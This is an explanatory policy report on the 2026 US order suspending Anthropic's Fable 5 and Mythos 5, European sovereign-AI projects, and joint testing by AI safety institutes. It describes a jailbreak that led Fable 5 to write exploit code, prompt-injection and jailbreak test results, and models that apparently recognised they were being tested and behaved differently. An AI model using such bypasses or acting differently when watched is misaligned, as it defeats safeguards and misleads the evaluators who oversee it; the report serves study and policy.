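In March 2025 ICAO, the ITU and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) also appealed to states in general. Their joint statement, published with ITU's *Protect satellite navigation from interference, UN agencies urge* (2025), expressed "grave concern" about jamming and spoofing and called on states to protect the navigation frequencies urgently. Each agency had issued warnings before, but Goward (2025), in *UN agencies denounce GNSS interference*, notes that this was their first joint warning. Four months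 later the Board observed "with great concern" that the interference had persisted. ICAO's assembly condemned Russia and North Korea by name that autumn, but the events of November 2026 suggest that this did not stop the jamming either.

The navigation committee responded in October 2025 with a recommendation, ICG's *GNSS Monitoring* (2025), that encourages states "to consider use of" interference monitoring so that they can warn users. An earlier draft offered "resourcing" and "deploying" as alternatives to "use of", either of which would have implied spending money. The recommendation describes its goal as a balance between civil safety and "national security interests", and it does not call for an end to jamming. In 2022 and 2023 the members had failed to agree even on a recommendation about giving notice of tests that interfere with signals.

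European regulators similarly accept that governments will jam navigation signals, and are trying to limit the harm. techUK's *ECC Recommendation on GNSS jamming/spoofing operations* describes a draft under which governments would coordinate authorised jamming with aviation and maritime authorities to reduce the risk to civilians "as far as practicable".

Countries with satellite navigation systems agreed to prevent accidental interference between their satellites in peacetime, but kept the ability to interfere deliberately. Their definition of compatibility even protects that ability, because under it encrypted signals should be kept separate from those of other systems.

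### Whether the modest agreement was worth having

Cooperation arguably made jamming somewhat more harmful, especially where operators have closed older navigation aids such as ground beacons. Cheap, accurate receivers encouraged airlines, ports and telephone networks to depend on very weak signals, and common frequencies let one jammer block several systems at once. But people had come to depend on GPS before the other systems were ready, and an army could jam GPS just as easily when it was the only system phones used.

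Without the agreement, there would probably have been the same jamming and accidental interference as well. No provider offered to give up jamming in exchange for a different signal plan, and the United States negotiated over Galileo largely to keep its ability to jam. The agreement required little of its members, made positions more accurate and let users keep navigating when an entire constellation failed. It also kept Russian and American officials working together on interference while Russia was jamming its neighbours, although the Baltic states have so far gained nothing from this.

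## The 2026 order that switched off Fable 5, and the projects to build AI elsewhere

In June 2026 the United States sent a letter ordering the company that ran two AI models to cut off foreigners' access. Unlike a jammer, which blocks navigation signals for everyone within range, whoever owns the satellites, the order applied only to that company's models. The company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and one stayed off for nearly three weeks. Many European politicians concluded that Europe needed its own AI, although most of the European projects to build it were already under way.

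### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic considered the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled humans, so it gave Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, selected organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 had much stricter safeguards and was open to the public. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and approved its release.

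Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He forbade the company to give foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he also threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day.

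The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### The reported way round the safeguards

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He gave no technical details. Officials told Anthropic orally that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards.

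The technique came from researchers at Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's earlier statement describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only these probably harmless requests, narrow if it unlocks a specific harmful ability, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities. Anthropic considered Amazon's technique minor, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak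 for Fable 5.

Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same work. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried on the exploit, including Kimi and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. If these results are right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 could not have kept this ability from Chinese military intelligence.

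Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in showing that the problem was small. Officials may also have worried more about what else a bypass might unlock than about the flaws in Amazon's report. The administration believed Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

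In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had carried it out, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It is hard to reconcile these accounts without seeing the evaluation.

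In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some people saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Later in June, the government also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, which suggests that its concern went beyond a quarrel with one company.

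### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler told Congress that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. There was no interagency review in this case.

This use of export controls is legally doubtful. Fable 5's users send prompts and receive answers, but never obtain the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department has also held that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

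The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers. The essay's counter-argument relies on how the rules treat ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form a computer runs, doesn't count as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code an export, the possibility of distillation may not make sharing a model's answers one either.

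The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but it restricted nationals of every country, including allies. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress questioned Lutnick about this in a letter on 18 June (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence showed a risk of military intelligence use, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government five days later.

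The controls ended before anyone settled the legal question. But Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A foreign government that relies on American AI therefore cannot easily tell when Washington may withdraw it.

### The conditions of return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all in the United States. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained restricted.

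On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, in a public statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Some web reports say this happened on 18 June, but members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June and referred to the model's "continued unavailability".

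*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with it on protocols for these and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

In its own, more detailed list, Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to help develop a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often. When the classifier blocked a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead.

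Much of this extended existing practice, since Anthropic had been working with the government on pre-release tests for nearly two years. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit powerful models up to 30 days before release. But after the events of June, a developer that declines has reason to fear an export order.

One of Anthropic's proposals addresses a gap that the dispute exposed. The company and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting a common scale with four criteria:

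- how much ability the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others can find it

The engineers who negotiated over Galileo had a similar problem, but they could express interference as one number. The harm from a jailbreak depends on the attacker's skill and on what other tools are available, so even a shared scale will probably leave more room for dispute.

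### Reactions abroad

Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports. He called the order another example of why Europe needed more technological sovereignty.

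Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody for the order but said that Canada would be at fault if it failed to "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg Government, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called Britain's AI capability the central question for its defence, and Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). *Dependence Day?*, by the French AI and Digital Council, France's official advisory council on AI, describes the suspension as a "kill switch" that had until then been only a threat.

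The immediate damage was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost it, but few can have come to depend on it in that time. Losing Mythos 5 mattered more to organisations that used it to repair their systems. For most governments, the order mainly changed their expectations. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Fortune that Europeans had always known about their dependence but had "never really felt" it.

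European researchers disagreed about what Europe should do. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to build and run capable models itself. Gitta Kutyniok, a mathematician in Munich, called for an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft maker that European countries built together. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should instead secure access through contracts linked to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade threats in case the United States broke them. Wachter favoured smaller, more efficient models, and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race.

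Röttger's approach is much cheaper, but a contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 available in June, because the company was obeying the US government. Its customers would have needed a promise from that government, or a threat serious enough to deter it from giving the order.

### The "trusted partners" talks

The leaders of the G7 group of large democracies met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still off. They discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that the partners could be countries or companies and would use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattack.

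French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier AI, but described their response as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. Some American officials had reportedly worried about degrading GPS for a similar reason. Supporters of the scheme also argued that sharing innovations among trusted partners would help to stop China catching up, according to sources in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

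The official summit text, the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), does not mention the scheme or promise anyone access to a model. The leaders asked finance ministers and central banks to study AI's risks and opportunities, and the G7's cyber experts to share more information where appropriate. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the American government on which foreign members of Project Glasswing could have access to Mythos 5.

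A "trusted partners" scheme would resemble the way navigation powers let allies use their encrypted signals. Members would have access but no control, as Britain would have had with Galileo's encrypted service after Brexit. The United States could still remove them from the list.

Chatham House also warned that restricting foreign access affects AI safety institutes outside the United States, and so weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. Britain's institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

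### Comparison with degrading GPS

The June order is much better documented than the stories about Kargil and the Taiwan Strait. It more closely resembles Selective Availability, the American practice of degrading the civil GPS signal. In both cases, foreign users relied on a service that the American government could restrict for its own security reasons, and had no part in the decision. The government later restored the service but kept the power to restrict it again.

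Degrading GPS affected all civilian users, whereas Lutnick's order was meant to affect only foreigners. Anthropic could not distinguish foreigners from Americans quickly enough, so Americans lost access too. That gave American companies a reason to object, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. If developers introduce reliable identity checks, a future order could cut off only foreigners and might meet less resistance from Americans.

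The reason for the order also made it easier to reverse. American forces degraded GPS to deny accuracy to possible enemies, and nothing civilian users did could remove that motive. The stated reason for the 2026 order was a weakness in one product, which the developer could repair. Allies lost access because the order covered every foreign national, although the fears behind it concerned China and Russia. The developer, a private company with revenue at stake, negotiated with officials almost daily. The controls lasted 18 days, while Selective Availability on GPS lasted for most of the 1990s.

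AI users also had more substitutes than GPS users did in the 1990s. Anyone who lost Fable 5 could use Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which were less capable but still useful. Switching to a foreign open-weight model protects users against the American government, but switching among the leading models does not, because they are mostly American.

### What Europe was already planning

The order gave European politicians a new argument for sovereign AI, but it did not lead to most of the projects now under way. The table lists the main projects.

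| Project | Main dates | Planned before the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Opened 13 February 2026; winner chosen 19 June | Yes |
| SPRIND competition (Germany) | Under way before June 2026 | Yes |
| European Technological Sovereignty Package | Published 3 June 2026 | Yes |
| AI gigafactories | Bidding opened 30 July 2026 | Yes, though bidding came later |
| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | Launched 2 December 2026 | Launched afterwards |

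The Frontier AI Grand Challenge is a competition to train one large European model. In *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the European Commission asked for a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters (mostly the model's weights). It encouraged a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some parts of the model for each piece of text. A model that uses a tenth of its parameters at a time needs roughly a tenth of the computing per word that a model of the same size would need if it used them all, so a developer with limited resources can train a larger one.

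The prize is up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of shared supercomputers, for one year. EuroHPC's machines have had tens of thousands of AI chips in total, so the winner would probably get the equivalent of one or two thousand. This is enough to train a serious model, but small for a project that aims to outperform the world's best models.

A week after the American order, the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, as the winner of the competition. EUROPA will build a model covering all 24 official EU languages and make it openly available (European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026)). The competition had been running since February, though the timing made the choice look like a response to the shutdown. Because the model will be open, European hospitals or ministries could keep using their copies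 even if Domyn failed or changed owners.

Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, has a separate competition to help teams start new frontier AI laboratories in Europe. It is looking for several teams with new ideas, while the Commission's competition supports one consortium with a fixed goal. Matthias Hein, a computer scientist in Tübingen, argued after the June order that Europe needs several providers, because nobody can count on companies to keep releasing open-weight models.

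The sovereignty package of 3 June is much larger on paper. It includes proposed laws on chips, cloud computing and AI, and aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission put the total investment at €422 billion over a decade but had not settled who would pay. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and blamed American pressure.

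The gigafactories are planned data centres for training and running large models. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU wants up to seven, at a cost of €30 billion, but that funders had committed only about €1 billion. If private funding falls through, as it did for Galileo, the public would have to pay several times what Galileo's planners expected to spend on deployment.

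### EFAI and the computing power it needs

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris on 2 December, with the support of the European Commission. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes it as an open, non-profit research laboratory. It is meant to work on ideas that are too long-term for private investors and need too much computing power for universities. The founders want it to look beyond large language models such as Claude and GPT.

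The initiative starts with more than €1 billion. Its private partners have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating states plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) a year for the same period. The founders present EFAI as a way to keep talented researchers in Europe and strengthen its industry, science and democracy. The June order may have helped them raise money, but these aims are older than the order.

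The computing commitment is easier to judge after converting it into chips. A year has 8,760 hours, so

*100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips running constantly.*

To compare this with the training of existing models, the hours have to become a number of arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and 40% of the maximum is a reasonable assumption for training. This gives 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With 3,600 seconds in an hour, the yearly total is

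*100,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.*

Newer chips could raise this figure two or three times, and older supercomputers could lower it.

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. On paper, EFAI's allocation for one year would be enough to train most of them, so the project looks much more competitive than its budget suggests.

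However, a frontier laboratory uses most of its research computing for experiments rather than final training runs. If EFAI spent a tenth of its computing time on final runs, the share Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, it would have about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations a year for them, well below Kaplan's figure. Serving a successful model to millions of people would take many more chips.

OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 was about 150 times that of EFAI's 11,400 chips, if those are similar to H100s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, EFAI's yearly allocation is worth about $200 million, roughly a twentieth of what Anthropic spent on computing for research and training in 2025.

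The hours may also be less useful than their total suggests. A large training run needs thousands of chips working at once, with fast connections between them. EFAI's hours come from public computers in several countries, which other scientists also use. A run that needed 10,000 chips in one place would have to take over much of a large machine.

Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent growth in models' abilities. A new laboratory using the same number of operations would therefore produce a weaker model until it learned or rediscovered the leaders' methods. The importance of algorithms could still favour a research laboratory such as EFAI, since a good new idea might save more computing than Europe could afford to buy. But finding one takes experiments, which need computing power, and Kaplan described computing power as perhaps the most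 important resource for AI research.

EFAI could therefore support a strong research programme and perhaps a model close to the frontier in some fields, but it is too small to replace what European users would lose if the United States cut off access to all its leading models.

### Projects elsewhere

Canada also acted before the order. On 4 June Carney presented a national AI strategy and warned that Canada depended too much on foreign suppliers and that others could use those suppliers' systems against Canadians (Newsday 2026). Later that month Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told G7 leaders that democracies should aim to produce both the most capable AI in the world and the second most capable.

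Several Asian governments had begun even earlier. India chose the start-up Sarvam AI in April 2025 to build a national language model, and South Korea selected five teams for a similar programme that August. Japan has private developers such as Sakana AI. These countries often want models that work well in their own languages, and American companies have less reason to perfect their models for those languages.

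The Gulf states have more money and energy than most countries with such plans. A research institute in Abu Dhabi has published open-weight models called Falcon since 2023, and Saudi Arabia founded a state AI company, Humain, in May 2025. Both countries still rely on American chips and partners. Chatham House mentions the United Arab Emirates among the places where American companies build data centres with US government support. These centres give the host country more computing power, but American suppliers keep much of the control.

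China is the main exception, because its companies have models near the frontier and publish the weights of many of them. A hospital in Brazil or a ministry in Kenya can download such a model and keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government later decides. Kimi K2.7's performance in Anthropic's tests suggests that the free alternative was already good enough for some of the security work at issue in June. The user still depends on China for newer versions, and may worry about hidden flaws or political bias in the model. Governments and researchers disagree about whether more such developers would make AI safer or more dangerous.

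A country with enough chips can run an open-weight model as its own AI system without paying to develop it. Satellite navigation has no close equivalent, because a country that distrusted GPS had to launch its own satellites or use another power's signal.

### The remaining dependence on chips

Almost all of these projects run on chips designed by American companies and made largely in Taiwan. The EU gigafactories will use American chips too, and one of EFAI's founding partners is AMD, an American chip company that competes with Nvidia. Nolan reports European Commission and Parliament figures showing that the EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing.

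The United States has stronger legal grounds for restricting chips than for restricting access to a model, because a chip is a physical object that crosses a border. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted a rule that would have capped exports of AI chips to many countries. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, which shows how quickly the terms of supply can change. The United States has also formed an alliance called Pax Silica to secure chip supplies among its partners, which include Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and, since February 2026, India. Members gain a more reliable supply but become more closely tied to American technology.

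Electricity is another constraint. Jonas Geiping, an AI researcher in Tübingen, pointed out in June that Germany's power generation had fallen to its 1985 level and that Europe lacked large data centres. Europe can address both problems itself, but slowly. Replacing American chip designers and Taiwanese factories would be far harder, and the EU's second chips law was still a proposal in June.

Building a model on imported chips still replaces the risk of sudden loss with one of slow decline. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours of the order. A ban on chip exports would stop new deliveries, and perhaps repairs and software updates, but the chips already in European data centres would keep working. Their owners would fall behind as the hardware aged.

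## The international network of AI testing institutes

If more states build frontier models, more governments will have to judge how dangerous each model is. They can combine those judgments only if their tests are comparable. The negotiators over GPS and Galileo similarly needed a shared way to calculate interference before they could agree on a limit. The nearest equivalent in AI is a network of ten government testing bodies, which has published three joint exercises since 2024. In those exercises, institutes sometimes got quite different results from the same model.

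### Members, legal standing and the change of name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Russia are not members. The UN committee on navigation systems includes all the rival providers, whereas most members of the AI network are American allies. The network's record is therefore better evidence of whether friendly governments can agree on measurement than of whether rivals can.

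The founders created the network with a mission statement, not a treaty. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations" that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI. The network cannot require a company to submit a model or a government to accept another member's result. The Paris call of November 2026, an international appeal on AI, supports the network.

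Members contribute unequal amounts of staff, translation and computing power to the exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined each member's documented role and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models, while Kenya and Canada had no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented computing power of its own.

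In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* highlighted the removal of "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from their names that year. The founding statement mentioned reducing harm, while the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* emphasised public trust, adoption of the technology and new jobs.

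The network's work has narrowed too. Its earlier exercises tested whether models would help with crime, but its first guidance, published in July 2026, mainly covers tests of what models can do. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025.

### The pilot exercise of 2024

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They used a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K and a reading test called SQuAD2.0. Some of the reading questions have no answer in the text, which tests whether the model will invent one. The table gives the results reported in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The F1 score for the reading test combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how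 much of the correct answer it includes.

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Method for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, Singapore's first result was 6.5 points below the American one, although both institutes had given the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams shared their code and the model's full responses, and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much they let the model write.

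The 9.4-point gap on SQuAD2.0 came from the American team's choices to spend longer improving its instructions and to ask the model to reason step by step. A government that received only the final scores could not have known that a faulty program caused the gap in the first test, while different methods caused the gap in the second.

The American institute ran a third test, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili.

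### Ten languages, two models

The second exercise, in February 2025, had a cybersecurity part and a larger multilingual part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual part, which tested whether Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 would help with crimes, invade privacy or violate copyright, and whether they could be jailbroken. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups.

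On average, human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which model received which score. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in languages other than English, especially against jailbreaks. In Japan's tests, hidden or conflicting instructions in the prompt misled one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

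Another AI model also graded the responses, to see whether it could replace the human reviewers. It disagreed with them on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of those in Telugu, an Indian language. A common mistake was to accept a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice.

### The exercise on agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that act through tools such as web browsers and programs. An agent can do harm directly, for example by sending someone's bank details to a stranger. It can also fail in more ways than a chatbot, which makes its test results harder to interpret. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this the network's largest exercise so far in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Every member except the United States took part.

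Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and ran its main tests. It gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated so that the models' actions could not affect real people. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as a request for a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the model had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. A third group was ambiguous, such as an instruction to send a document to someone who shared a name with other contacts.

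Among the other members, Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, France repeated the test with another model and changed the instructions for the AI grader, and South Korea varied the size of the models and the randomness of their answers. Members also translated tasks into their own languages and checked the results.

The larger model, whose weights are closed, behaved acceptably in 46% of tasks on average, with a range of 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller open-weight model averaged 23%, with a range of 14% to 35%. With only 156 tasks, the usual 95% margin for a pass rate near 50% is *1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/156) ≈ 0.08*, or about 8 points either way, so many of the differences between languages may be due to chance.

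These low scores partly reflect incompetence. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, and such failures could lower their scores. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Canada's analysts found that both agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, probably because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The analysts expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

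The two AI graders disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, and Kenya, which checked the Kiswahili results, had no control over the grading software. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such mistakes had the least say over the tools.

Britain led the cybersecurity part. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, called E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles, in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Each model normally had ten attempts at every puzzle. Seah and colleagues compare settings more than institutes, so their results show what could make two institutes disagree:

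- **Choice of puzzles:** This mattered most. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on the easier set, Intercode, and about 10% on the professional-level set, Cybench. Model F succeeded in about 57% and 8%.
- **Prompts:** More structured instructions lowered Model E's score on Intercode by about five points, but the overall statistical analysis found no significant effect.
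- **Length limit:** Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million words or parts of words, produced almost no extra successes.
- **Randomness:** Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the least and most random settings, while Model F's changed little.

UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, and the full report's list of key findings both say that Model F was the one that got worse with more randomness. The detailed figures suggest it was Model E, so someone probably confused the labels.

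Faults in the test itself also lowered scores. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In a hacking test, faults like these make a model look less dangerous than it is.

### How one change can move a score across a threshold

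The number of attempts can matter as much as the model. Suppose a government requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of 100 hacking tasks. The model being tested always solves 20 of them and never solves another 40. On each of the remaining 40, it has a 20% chance of success per attempt. An institute that allows one attempt per task should expect a score of

*20 + 40 × 0.2 = 28%.*

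A second institute allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds. The chance that all ten fail is *0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107*, so this institute should expect

*20 + 40 × (1 − 0.107) ≈ 56%.*

The model is far below the threshold at the first institute and above it at the second. Such mixed results are common in practice. Model E had both successful and failed attempts on 49% of the Intercode puzzles, and Model F did on 57%.

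The two institutes' tests measure the danger from different kinds of attacker. A test with ten attempts is better for an attacker who can keep trying, and a test with one attempt is better for an attacker whom the first failure would expose. The government's threshold is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the number of attempts and how to count them.

The choice of grader can have a similar effect. In the second exercise, Japan compared human and AI grades for 400 of one model's responses. Humans judged 81 (about 20%) unacceptable, while the AI grader judged only 41 (about 10%) unacceptable. A rule that allowed up to 15% unacceptable responses would have passed the model on the AI's grades but failed it on the human grades.

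*Best Practice* (July 2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends grading all models in the same way. If the aim is to find out what a model can do, however, each model may need its own prompt, because a prompt that suits one may work badly for another. Evaluators should develop their prompts on one set of questions and report results only from a separate set, so that they don't tune the prompt to the final test. They should also record which company's servers ran the model, since some providers run compressed versions that are less capable.

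A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In the agent exercise, one agent created a fake identity as asked, but described the task as a simulation and advised responsible use. Reviewers noticed at least two such cases in the English tests for one model and five for the other. Both models date from 2025 or earlier. Realistic tools make suspicion less likely, but the guidance warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Two institutes using different simulations could therefore see different behaviour without knowing why.

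### Whether AI can have a common measure

The 0.1-decibel limit on interference between GPS and Galileo applies to a physical quantity, but a model's ability to help with hacking has no physical unit. Any score for that ability depends on the test's tasks and procedure as well as the model.

A common measure is still possible if governments agree on the procedure. Engineers measure the hardness of metals this way, pressing a standard tip into the surface with a fixed force, and the resulting number is meaningful only together with the method. AI institutes could similarly agree on the tasks, prompts, number of attempts and grading. Before testing a new model, each could run the same open-weight model, which would reveal faults like the one in Singapore's first result.

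However, AI tests stop being useful much sooner than hardness tests. The pilot's organisers already considered GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 probably too easy to distinguish between good models. Published questions can also end up in training data, so a model scores well because it has seen them before. Keeping the questions secret prevents this but stops outsiders from repeating the test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Canadian proposal to publish the purpose and method of a test while withholding dangerous details, such as biological or cybersecurity questions.

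Whether a model's answer is acceptable can also depend on the country's laws. One prompt in the second exercise was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, so the request was legal. These legal differences matter less for hacking or biological weapons, where a common standard would be most useful.

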